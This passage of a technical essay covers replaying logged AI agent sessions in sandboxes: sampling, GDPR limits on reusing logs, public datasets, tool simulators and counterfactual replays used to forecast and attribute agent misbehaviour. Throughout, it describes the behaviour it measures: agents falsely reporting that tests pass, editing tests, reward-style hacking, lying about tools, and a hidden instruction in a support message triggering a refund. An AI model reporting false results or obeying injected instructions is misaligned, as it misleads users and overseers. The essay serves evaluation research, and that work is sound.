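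Incomplete logs also bias the sample. For the Codex experiment, Williams and colleagues sampled roughly 120,000 sessions uniformly, but only from traffic for which they had the full state of the code. If the excluded sessions tended to involve several repositories or remote machines, the sample would underrepresent that work. The company should therefore publish how many sessions it lost at each step, as the study of overeager agents did for its pool.

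### What OpenAI's privacy rules leave out

OpenAI's main study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. An automated process removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before the researchers used any conversation. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons.

They also excluded several kinds of traffic altogether:

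- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex
- conversations with file attachments, which their pipeline couldn't yet process

The last of these rules is a technical limit, and the others are reasonable protections. But agents do much of their work in the traffic these rules exclude. The repository agent would reach its model through an API or a coding product, probably under a business contract, and it handles files all day. So none of the 1.3 million conversations closely resembles its work, and adding another million from the same source wouldn't help.

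The Codex experiment fills only part of the gap because it used sessions from OpenAI employees. People who build language models probably give agents different tasks than an insurance company's developers would, and may notice mistakes sooner.

The company can at least work out how much an exclusion could matter. If a share e of the work is missing from the sample, the true rate is

$$r = (1 - e)\,r_{\text{sampled}} + e\,r_{\text{missing}}$$

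Suppose 40% of the agent's work is missing and the sampled work shows a rate of 1%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%, which is too wide a range to be useful. It is more useful to calculate how high the rate in the missing work would have to be to change the decision. If the company would hold back a release at an overall rate of 2%, the missing work would need a rate of 3.5%, which is plausible for sessions with production credentials.

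### Why agent logs are hard to clean

In a chat, most personal information comes from what the user typed. An agent also reads files, queries databases and opens tickets, and the results all end up in its log. The repository agent's history might contain a database password from a configuration file, thousands of lines of confidential source code, and a bug report with the address of a customer who never used the agent or agreed to anything.

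*SWE-chat* uses Microsoft's Presidio to look for names, email addresses and phone numbers in every user and assistant turn, and TruffleHog to look for credentials such as API keys. The dataset includes only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, which largely settles whether the source code can be shared. A private company's repository has no such licence, and a tool that scans only the user and assistant turns would miss a customer's address in the output of a database query.

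Automated cleaning can also damage the replay. If it replaces a password with the word "REDACTED", the agent may stop to ask for the password or start searching for it, which it had no reason to do in the original session. If a test in the repository checks for a particular email address, replacing the address in one file but not another makes the test fail. That would be a particular problem for the invented claim, which concerns what the agent says after a failed test run. Cleaning can also break the version history, because Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifiers in a cleaned repository no longer match those in the log.

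Cleaning a history can also remove the opportunity to misbehave. An agent can't leak a credential that has been deleted, so a replay would show no leak even if the agent would have leaked the credential had it been there.

A better method is to replace each secret with a fake one of the same format, and use the same fake everywhere in the transcript, the files and the tool results. The agent can still leak the fake secret, and the grader can search for it. To measure how much cleaning still changes the agent's behaviour, the company could replay a few hundred prefixes in a secure environment before and after cleaning, and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

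According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the makers of TraceLab, a collection of logs from developers' local agents, remove the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release. This protects the developers well, and the remaining data may be fine for studying how long agents work, but the histories can't be replayed because no model can continue from what is left.

Collecting less data avoids part of the problem. In the user study for *SWE-WhatIf*, participants supplied their own coding sessions, and the interface uploaded nothing beyond the third exchange after the last message from which a replay could start. The company could likewise copy into its test environment only the prefixes it has sampled.

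### Purpose, deletion and contracts

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that contains personal data. Removing names doesn't necessarily exempt a log. Under Recital 26, data is personal if someone could attribute it to a person using additional information. The repository and commit times may still identify the author of a session without names.

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. The company collected its logs to run a coding agent, so it has to ask whether testing a new model is compatible with that purpose.

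One of the two main ways to justify reusing the histories is Article 5 of the GDPR, which treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. Under Recital 159, "scientific research" is interpreted broadly and includes privately funded work, so a replay study meant for publication has a reasonable case for qualifying. A routine check before each release is harder to justify as research.

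The other route is Article 6(4), which applies where the organisation has neither consent for the new purpose nor a specific law that permits it. It lists factors to weigh: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The link is close here because checking an agent is part of running it responsibly. The consequences depend on who reads the flagged sessions, and the company's case becomes much weaker if managers use them to judge their engineers.

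Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the organisation relied, with an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. A replay project makes erasure harder because it copies data into prefixes, sandboxes and samples for graders, and the company must be able to find every copy. That requires an index linking people to sessions, which de-identification tries to remove. Article 11 eases this conflict somewhat, because an organisation that can show it cannot identify someone need not act on that person's erasure request unless the person provides information that makes identification possible.

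Deletion also affects comparisons over time. If the company tests one model on 5,000 prefixes in October and another on the 4,300 that remain in March, part of any difference in their results may come from the 700 deleted since October. The company should compare the two models only on the prefixes that remain.

Contracts can be stricter than the general law. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a provider that processes personal data on a customer's behalf may do so only on the customer's documented instructions, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. A model developer therefore can't decide on its own to replay a business customer's sessions for its own purposes. Some customers also have agreements, often called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs, so it has nothing to replay.

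The customer may still have its own logs. In the repository example, the company is the customer, so it may be able to run a study that the model's developer cannot. If it runs a model organism on rented hardware, the hardware provider may become another processor of the data and need its own contract.

### Substitutes for private logs

Researchers without a product of their own have to rely on histories that somebody else has saved, donated or published.

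The Claude Code logs from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are realistic and detailed, but they come from the staff of one government body, and Sonnet 4.5 generated all of them. A replay with another model would start from a history in Sonnet's style.

Donated transcripts can come with conditions. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, research fellows in Cambridge and Boston gave Claude Code transcripts for internal use only, so the public release includes the code, prompts and summary figures but not the transcripts. Other people can apply the method to new transcripts but can't check the result on the original ones.

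*EvalDetectBench* is public and more varied. Of its 333 transcripts of real use, 145 are agentic. Most of these come from DataClaw, whose share covers 29 models and five scaffolds. Another 13 transcripts come from a collection in which the agents' operators had flagged misbehaviour such as deleting data or taking unauthorised actions. Those could be valuable as positive controls because the misbehaviour arose in real work. However, 145 sessions are far too few for estimating rates.

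Larger public collections exist for coding. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 *SWE-chat* sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves coding-agent conversations as text files. The researchers found the SpecStory files by searching GitHub. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to share their sessions, but some SpecStory users may have committed their files to a public repository without thinking about research.

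*AgentLogs* is larger still, with 635,886 sessions on 40,565 popular GitHub repositories. It covers cloud agents, which run on GitHub's servers rather than on a developer's machine. Each session links to the automated workflow that ran it, which might help rebuild the environment. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent.

Much less data is available outside coding. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) limits its claims to coding agents because the researchers couldn't check their findings on other kinds of agents. One candidate dataset, GUI-Odyssey, records the action type and screen position for each step but none of the agent's text. The researchers couldn't process a second dataset in time.

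| Source | Can outsiders get it? | Main weakness for replay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's own logs | No | One workplace and one model |
| Fellows' donated transcripts | No | Nobody else can check the result |
| Agentic part of *EvalDetectBench* | Yes | Few sessions, often with no record of the scaffold |
| *SWE-chat* | Yes | Early adopters, mostly using Claude Code |
| SpecStory files | Yes | Unclear whether developers expected this use |
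| *AgentLogs* | Yes | Nearly all from one agent |
| WildChat | Yes | Old, short chats rather than agent work |

Most of these sources would also poorly represent an agent that has worked for six weeks. The 100 sessions in the study of overeager agents have a median of eight turns. Researchers could put a repository's *SWE-chat* sessions in order, since the dataset links them to commits, but any notes the agent kept outside the repository would probably be missing.

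### The WildChat test

WildChat is the only one of these substitutes that anyone has checked against a developer's private data. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and collected about a million conversations from people who agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model write the final response again. They graded the new responses for their tracked categories of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after release. They measured error as a factor:

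$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{predicted}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{predicted}}\right)$$

The error is the factor by which a prediction is too high or too low, so predicting 10 cases per 100,000 when the real rate is 25 gives an error of 2.5. The mean error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer using them to choose between two models would still be misled about one time in three.

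Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers generally don't give them a model's raw reasoning. To imitate their position, Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader. The mean error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference too small to rule out chance. Sheahan and Carroll's longer account, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), adds o3 and GPT-5 and reports errors of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly threefold. This makes sense, since an outsider who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model had doubts.

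These results are better than one might expect from data in which about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer and 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat histories at a rate similar to its rate in real deployment. The models that produced those older conversations had never shown this behavior, so old histories can reveal faults specific to a new model.

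Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four developers on WildChat, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or giving in too easily. They add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

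Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories that seemed most connected to agentic work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a task is complete. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, unless the two averages were calculated differently, so the finding that errors are larger for agentic categories is more trustworthy than the size of the difference. The repository claim also concerns lying about finished work.

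Even those six categories were measured against ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic does. Nobody in either study compared a public collection of agent sessions with private agent traffic, and Williams and colleagues say that agentic settings would need separate validation. *SWE-chat* is the obvious public collection to use. OpenAI or Anthropic could replay its sessions with a released model and publish how much the resulting rates differ from those in its own coding product, without releasing any customer sessions. Until a developer does so, an outsider who finds, say, a 2% rate of false test reports in *SWE-chat* has no measurements for converting it into a rate for anyone else's agents.

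## Rebuilding the agent's tools, files and memory in a sandbox

Once the company has chosen its prefixes, it can restart one, for example one where a user has asked the agent to fix some failing tests. If the model under test replies with a command to run them, the company needs a way to produce the command's output.

The ideal answer would come from the repository, the issue tracker and the network as they were on that day in September, but much of that no longer exists. *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust*, on tianpan.co, points out that a log doesn't preserve the agent's stored notes, which may have expired since, or records that an outside service has deleted. If the company connected the model to its live systems instead, Williams and colleagues warn, an unreleased model could cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to forecast. The risk is worse with a model organism,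 because the company would be giving real credentials to a model trained to misbehave.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

A replay can use a different source for each call.

| Source of the answer | Useful for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | Calls that the original agent also made, including ones that failed | It has nothing for a new call, and it goes stale once the files change |
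| Restored snapshot, where the command really runs | Reading, editing and testing code | It contains only what somebody saved |
| Simulated result | Almost any call, including destructive ones | It can be plausible but false |
| Read-only live service | Documentation, package lists and tickets | It shows today's world and can't accept changes |

Reusing recorded tool results takes the least work, and commercial software already supports it. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* describes one such product, which lets the user choose whether a model's call that isn't in the recording makes the replay fail, returns a preset result or returns an error. If the user sets no policy, these calls currently go through to the live tools, and the guide warns that a replayed refund would refund the card again.

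How the company handles missing calls can bias a safety study. If it discards every run with a missing call, it mostly keeps runs in which the new model did what the old one had done, and loses those most likely to contain a new kind of misbehaviour. Returning an error can instead cause misbehaviour, since Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. For the same reason, a replay should reproduce any outage from the original session.

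A restored snapshot gives better results for local commands, because the sandbox actually runs them. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a study of statistical analyses by coding agents, every replay starts from an identical copy of the original agent's workspace. Those agents had limited internet access and were told to use it only to read technical documentation. That may be fine for statistics, but a company testing for misbehaviour should block network access rather than rely on an instruction that a misbehaving model might ignore.

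If nobody saved a copy of the workspace, the company can try to rebuild it by running the recorded commands again. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) did this with agents that were fixing real GitHub issues. Each replay began in a fresh container, a disposable, isolated software environment, and ran every recorded command up to the restart point. Across 708 replays and 11,702 commands, all but one gave the same return code as in the recording. A return code only marks success or failure, so the printed output could still have differed.

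The prefixes in that experiment averaged about 17 commands. At the same error rate, a history of 5,000 commands would have roughly a 35% chance of at least one mismatch:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{11{,}702}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.35$$

For six weeks of work the chance is probably higher, because many commands would have depended on the network. Saving snapshots as the agent works is safer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) takes a snapshot of the conversation, the agent's and tools' states, and the random seed before each user turn. That schedule would suit the company, which restarts sessions at user messages.

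The company should restore the installed packages as well as the code, because a test that failed in September may pass in October if the sandbox installs the newest version of a library. It should also set the sandbox's clock to the original date where tests or access tokens depend on the date.

Read-only access to live services fills some of the gaps, but it can reveal the answer to the model. If the original session ended with a fix and somebody then closed the ticket, a model replaying that session today would find the ticket closed and the fix attached. Read-only access can also leak data, because a search query can carry a password to an outside service without changing anything there.

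For the repository, a sensible rule is to run every local command in the snapshot and to use recorded results for outside services unless the model has done something that would change those results. The simulator handles the remaining calls, including any attempt to deploy code.

### Language models as tools

A tool simulator is a language model that invents the result a tool call would have returned. Williams and colleagues build on ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024 as a way to identify the risks of agents in a sandbox emulated by a language model. Researchers can safely let an agent try to delete a production database, because the simulator returns a believable confirmation without affecting any real database.

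A simulator can easily contradict itself, though. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the same call can get a different answer the second time, so it stores past calls and responses and puts them in the simulator's prompt. *Gecko* (2026) also keeps a compact description of what earlier calls changed and bases each new reply on it. This way, a ticket that the agent closed ten calls ago should still be closed when the agent lists its tickets.

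The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) is an agent. Before it replies, it searches recorded traces for how the real environment behaved and checks the current state of the session. When it has to produce content that the real environment would already have held, such as the text of an old ticket, its instructions are to make up something plausible and record the uncertainty. The company could use these records to find the flagged runs in which the misbehaviour followed an invented fact.

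*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can simulate tools under favourable conditions. Seven models were each given the full state of an environment and a tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change the call would make. The models almost never changed the state when they should have left it alone. On calls that did change something, GPT-5.4 produced the exact reply 75.7% of the time but the correct new state only 22.7% of the time, which was close to the best result of the seven.

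The gap between those two figures is a problem for replay. For GPT-5.4 and three other models, 50% to 64% of failures on calls with at least three changes came with a fully correct reply. An agent would have no reason to doubt such a reply, and the error would surface only when a later call depended on the wrong state.

The scoring was so strict that one wrong timestamp made the whole state count as wrong, even though some timestamps can't be predicted without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Three-quarters of the company's simulated changes therefore wouldn't necessarily be wrong in a way that matters, but the result is a good reason to execute a command rather than simulate it whenever the sandbox can run it.

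Ordinary code can also imitate a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates personal applications with code and compares the simulated tools with the real ones. For each recorded call, the researchers infer the real application's state and load it into the simulator. Otherwise a simulated tool with correct logic might fail only because it lacked a user's record. Writing such a simulator takes effort, but it could be worthwhile for the company's deployment tool, which the agent uses often and which probably has only a few functions.

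### OpenAI's realism test

Williams and colleagues tested a language-model simulator on their set of about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the original sessions and GPT-5.5 in the replays, where another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** The simulator could return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
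- **The code as it was.** A container held the repository at the right commit, along with any untracked files. The simulator could run commands there if they needed no network or other outside state.
- **A database of other tool calls.** The simulator could look up calls and responses from other conversations to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator could consult read-only versions of services to work out what a network call would probably have returned.

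The simulator in this design is thus partly a dispatcher, which runs real commands where it can and invents the rest.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a shared prefix and two versions of the agent's final turn in random order, one real and one from a replay with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated turn in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, where 50% is chance. Every aid they tested appeared to help by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

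This impressive improvement makes simulated tools look workable for agents that do complex work, but it doesn't show that the simulated results were correct. The judge was a language model of the same generation as the simulator, so the two may miss the same errors. For example, the judge might not notice that a service named in a simulated reply doesn't exist, while an engineer who knows the codebase might notice at once.

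The researchers also used agents to tune the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more discerning. Because the judge improved too, the final score doesn't simply reflect a weak judge. But it measures only one tuned simulator against one tuned judge, and a new judge could detect flaws that this one was not tuned to find.

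An average near 50% can also hide errors that are easy to spot. The real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge saw differences between the models as well as between the tools. Suppose it always caught the simulator in 40% of pairs, but in the other 60% it took GPT-5.5's work for the real thing 82.5% of the time because it looked more professional. The simulated turns would still win

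$$0.4 \times 0\% + 0.6 \times 82.5\% = 49.5\%$$

of the time, even though two-fifths of them contained an obvious mistake. This example is invented, but the published average can't rule it out.

For a forecast, it matters more whether simulated tools change how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own sessions, and found rates similar to those in real internal traffic. I find this more reassuring than the judge's score, especially as a poor match between test and production environments caused most of their largest errors in forecasting ChatGPT's behaviour. The company could run the same check on its own agent before it replays any new model. If the old model behaves very differently in the sandbox than it did in September, the sandbox is probably missing something important.

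### When the new model leaves the recorded path

Suppose an agent working in the repository ran the tests and saw three failures in the discount code. It edited that code, ran the tests again and saw one failure, which it reported to the user. The company now replays the session with a new model, starting from the user's request.

1. The new model runs the tests. The original agent started with the same command and the files haven't changed, so the recorded result of three failures is correct.
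2. The new model searches the issue tracker for "discount rounding". The original agent never did this, so there is no recorded answer. The simulator invents a ticket in which a colleague explains that the rounding rule changed on purpose.
3. The new model believes the ticket. It leaves the code alone and changes the numbers that the tests expect.
4. It runs the tests again. The command matches one in the recording, where the result was one failure, but that result belonged to different files. If the sandbox runs the tests on the edited files, they all pass.
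5. The new model tells the user that the tests pass and that it updated them to follow the new rule. It then adds a comment to the ticket, and the simulator has to invent a response to a comment on a ticket that never existed.

A grader now has to decide whether the model tampered with the tests. The edit would be reasonable if the ticket were real. But the real tracker may have had no such ticket, and without one the model might have fixed the code properly. The run is some evidence of how the model treats a colleague's explanation, but very little evidence of what it would have done in September.

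Using only recorded results would have caused another problem at step 4. The model would have seen one test failure after an edit that should have fixed everything. If it had then told the user that the tests passed, the grader would have flagged a lie that the sandbox had partly caused. This matters for the company's claim about false test reports because many models rerun the tests immediately after a fix.

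Gonuguntla measured how quickly replays diverge from the recorded run. He restarted agents 30% or 70% of the way through a task and replaced a small model with a larger one, or the reverse. Each replay was paired with a control in which the original model continued. In restarts at the 30% point, a larger replacement model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of replays, compared with 35% in the controls. For a smaller replacement model, the figures were 77% and 6%.

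Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps came before the first difference when the model was changed early, compared with 34% to 39% when it was changed late, probably because the new model then inherited more finished work. Even some controls diverged quickly. In early restarts with the smaller model, whose serving software gave inconsistent results, this share was only 27%.

These numbers probably overstate how soon a recording becomes useless. Gonuguntla counted any change in the text of a command as a difference, but a model that lists a folder with a slightly different command hasn't changed any files, so later recorded results may still be correct. The models were also small, and on their own they solved at most 3% of the tasks. Still, a company that changes models should expect the new model to issue a command with no recorded answer early in the run, often as its first command.

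The new model's result when it attempted the whole task alone is no substitute for a live replay. Gonuguntla used such results to predict the outcomes of the same changes of model. The method missed all three cases in which the changed run succeeded, and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Five cases are too few to give an error rate, but one obvious reason for the method to fail is that a model that takes over halfway inherits files and mistakes it would not have produced itself.

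The company can reduce this problem by labelling every tool result as recorded, executed, simulated or live, and reporting the misbehaviour rate separately for runs that relied on simulated results. When the grader flags one of those runs, the company can repeat it with several different simulated answers. If the model in the example changes the tests only when the ticket includes approval to do so, the finding depends on the ticket. The finding is much stronger if the model changes them whatever the tracker returns.

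### Old scaffolds, notes and summaries

The sandbox also needs the same scaffold as the original session. To reproduce a session from September, for example, the company should run the September version of the software, with the same instructions and tool definitions. ZenML's tool does this by default, but it can also run an old session with new code.

However, that tool replays a session from the beginning, so the agent generates every step again. This works for a short conversation about a refund. For an agent with six weeks of history, regenerating every step would replace the old decisions and mistakes whose influence the company wants to study. To test such an agent, the company has to keep the history up to the restart point and generate only what follows.

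The notes should come from the same moment as the prefix. The agent's current notes may include a lesson it wrote down after the session, such as the cause of the failing test. Each replay also needs its own copy of the notes. Otherwise, one run could change what the next one reads or, if the setup is careless, write to the live agent's memory. ZenML's *Mastra*, a guide to recording agents built with the Mastra framework, describes an option to isolate memory during replays, which users have to turn on.

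Some scaffolds also update memory in the background. tianpan.co describes a choice between replaying those updates, which amounts to simulating the whole session, and freezing the memory as it was. Freezing is simpler and probably accurate enough for a replay of a single turn. It would be misleading over a week of simulated work, because the agent would never see the notes it had just written.

The replay should also use the recorded context summary word for word, because a newly generated one might include a rule that the original left out. If the context fills up again during the replay, the scaffold should produce the next summary as it would in real use. If the working model writes the summaries in that scaffold, a new model's summaries are part of the behaviour under test.

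Even when the tools, files and memory are restored correctly, the new model inherits a history written in the old model's style. *EvalDetectBench* tested whether regenerating the end of a conversation removes this trace of the old model. It replaced up to nine of the last messages with a new model's own, then had that model judge whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. The identity of the original model explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in those judgments, with no steady decline as more messages were replaced. A model that takes over an old session may therefore behave partly as its predecessor did, or may react to the unfamiliar style.

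Before upgrading the scaffold, the company will also want to try old histories in the new version. Suppose the upgrade replaces the "edit file" tool with "apply patch". The old transcript contains many calls to a tool that no longer exists, and the model may copy them and get errors. The company can translate the old calls into the new format, but then it is testing the model on a history that no agent produced.

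The best solution depends on whether users can resume old sessions after the upgrade. If they can, the company should load the old transcript just as the new scaffold would, including any errors. If every user starts a fresh session, the repository and the notes carry over but the old transcript does not, so the company should restore those two and start the new agent's session with the next user message. In both cases it should run the real scaffold rather than an imitation, which also gives the model fewer signs that it is in a test.

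### Tools in the history but out of reach

*EvalDetectBench* avoids nearly all of this work by giving the replayed model no tools, because its researchers didn't have the developers' local environments. This shortcut is reasonable for their purpose, since a model needs no tools to judge whether a transcript looks like a test.

The shortcut is much worse for studying what an agent does. The model can't carry out a harmful action, and it can't run the tests either, so it has to say so or guess the result. A guess could look like the false report that the company is trying to count. The measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore be too high or too low, and the company wouldn't know which.

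A simple improvement is to give the model the real tool definitions and stop the replay at its first call, before the tool returns a result. This needs no sandbox and only one response per prefix, so the company could do it for thousands of histories. It would show whether the model starts by running the tests, editing them or reporting success without checking. But an honest model and a dishonest one might both start by running the tests. To see what each tells the user afterwards, the company needs a copy of the code in which the tests can run.

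## Replaying a history with one thing changed

Once the tests can run in the sandbox, the company can investigate why its agent misbehaved. Suppose the agent told a user in September that the tests had passed when they hadn't. An engineer reads the transcript and finds that in week two the agent saved a note that the discount tests were unreliable. The agent might have made the same false report without the note, even though the note looks like the cause.

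Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't show whether an agent's history caused its failure, because a cause and a coincidence look the same in it. They propose restoring the agent at a point before the failure, changing only the history it sees, and letting it continue.

### The procedure

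A counterfactual replay has six steps.

1. Write down the one factor to change, the behaviour to count and the grader's instructions.
2. Choose the branching points, the moments where a replay takes over from the recording.
3. Restore the agent at each branching point and rerun it several times without changing anything. These runs are the control.
4. Restore the same point, change the one factor, and rerun the agent equally often.
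5. Shuffle the outputs and have the grader label them without knowing which condition each came from.
6. At each branching point, subtract the control's rate of misbehaviour from the rate in the changed condition. Then average the differences.

With n branching points and R runs per condition at each, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} g(\text{changed}_{ij}) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} g(\text{unchanged}_{ij})\right]$$

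where g is again the grader's label for a run.

The control must be a set of new runs. The recording came from the live system, so comparing it with the changed runs would mix the effect of the change with the effect of the sandbox. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests replacements for single actions, calls its control a paired placebo. It restores the state before the action, repeats the agent's original action, and samples new continuations, just as it does for the replacement. Before running either, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the recording byte for byte.

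That check is worth copying because a restored state can be subtly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. In all 24 states, five copies of the snapshot behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every mismatch. The final grades never differed, but a scripted policy made the choices, and a language model might react to an extra tool failure.

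The company should also alternate between runs of the two conditions. If it runs the control on Monday and the changed condition on Friday, the effect of an update by the model's provider on Wednesday could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

A grader that reads the whole transcript will see whether the old notes are there. To keep the grading blind, the company can show the grader only the output, the tool results and any rules the agent had to follow. The grader must see the same rules in both conditions, or it may excuse a broken rule in the runs where the agent couldn't see that rule.

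### Why one rerun proves nothing

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent makes the false report in 30% of reruns from this branching point with the note in place. The engineer deletes the note, reruns the agent once and gets an honest report. That would happen 70% of the time even if the note had no influence.

The rarer the behaviour, the easier it is to mistake chance for a fix. If the false report occurs in 5% of reruns, an engineer who deletes an irrelevant line from the history and reruns it once has a 95% chance of not seeing the report. The company investigated this session because something went wrong in it, so the next run would probably have looked better even with no change.

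Even 20 reruns of each version may be too few to tell whether the change had an effect. If the agent misbehaves in 6 of 20 unchanged runs and in 1 of 20 without the note, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

It would help if the company could switch the randomness off. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) avoids randomness by using a deterministic physics simulation. It takes a snapshot, continues one branch untouched and disturbs the other, so any difference between the branches must come from the disturbance.

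Hosted language models rarely allow a run to be repeated exactly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that their output varies even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. Even an exactly repeatable model would still need several runs, because removing the note changes the text it reads, and the same random numbers then no longer lead to comparable choices.

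### Where to branch

The branching point should come before the decision under study, which the agent often makes before it takes the harmful action. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order and decides to refund it, and only then issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

Shah finds the decision by restarting at each step in turn and letting the same model choose again. Restarting at an early step also means choosing again at every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. He therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. So far he has validated this rule only on artificial cases with a known answer.

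In the repository, the user's request to fix the tests would be a good branching point, as long as the scaffold has loaded the note by then. Restarting just before the final message would probably be too late, since the agent may already have decided not to run the tests again.

Taking the branching point from a known failure suits an investigation of one incident. To find out how much old notes affect the agent's work overall, the company should instead take its branching points from the sample it drew earlier.

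### Changes that isolate drift

Most changes to a history alter more than one thing. Deleting six weeks of notes removes the information in them and also shortens the context. A second comparison can often separate the two effects.

| Change | What it tests | A useful second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the history | Whether a long conversation changes behaviour | Filler of the same length as the removed part |
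| Clear the memory, or restore an earlier version | Whether the saved notes matter | Neutral notes of the same number and length |
| Swap the scaffold | Whether the software around the model matters | The old scaffold with one new component |
| Restate the original instruction | Whether the agent has lost track of a rule | An irrelevant reminder in the same place |
| Remove one past event | Whether that event matters | Removal of a similar event that should be harmless |

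*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) applies this method to context management. It keeps everything the agent has done fixed, edits only the context the model can see, and samples the same number of next decisions from each version of the context.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents an agent received at one step of a search task, then lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this for every document at every step and attributes whatever the agent does differently to the missing document. That would be safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, so a company using a hosted model would also need reruns with nothing deleted.

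Removing an event from a coding session can leave later messages that still refer to it. If an engineer deletes a user's message saying "skip the slow tests", the agent's reply "OK, I'll skip them" no longer makes sense. Replacing the message with a harmless one and editing the reply to match is usually better. The opposite test inserts the suspected cause into a history that never contained it. For example, if a note causes false reports, adding it to clean sessions should produce some.

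Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when causes interact. Suppose one note calls the tests unreliable, another says that the user dislikes long reports, and the agent misreports only when both are present. Removing either note stops the behaviour, so each looks fully responsible. If two notes contain the same bad advice, removing just one changes nothing, so neither looks responsible. With only two suspected causes, the company can run all four combinations. When there are more, Shah averages each step's contribution over many combinations of the others. In an artificial case where two steps jointly caused a failure, this method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

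### What the comparison assumes

Williams and colleagues took the idea of replay as a counterfactual from *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2013), which used online advertising as its example. It treats a change to a deployed learning system as an intervention, in which one part changes and the others work as before. The question is how the outcome would have differed.

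For the company to say that the old notes caused the difference, several things have to be true:

- The edit changed only the notes. If the shorter context also delays the next summary, the comparison measures both.
- Both conditions started from the same files, tools and date.
- The replays didn't affect one another, for instance through a shared memory folder.
- Nothing else differed between the conditions, such as the model's version or how often the sandbox crashed.
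- The edited history could have occurred in real work.

The last assumption is easy to violate. Suppose that in week three the old note led the agent to delete a test. If the company removes the note and every mention of the deletion but keeps today's files, the agent finds a test missing and nothing in its history explains why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about combining a corrected history with files that still contain the damage.

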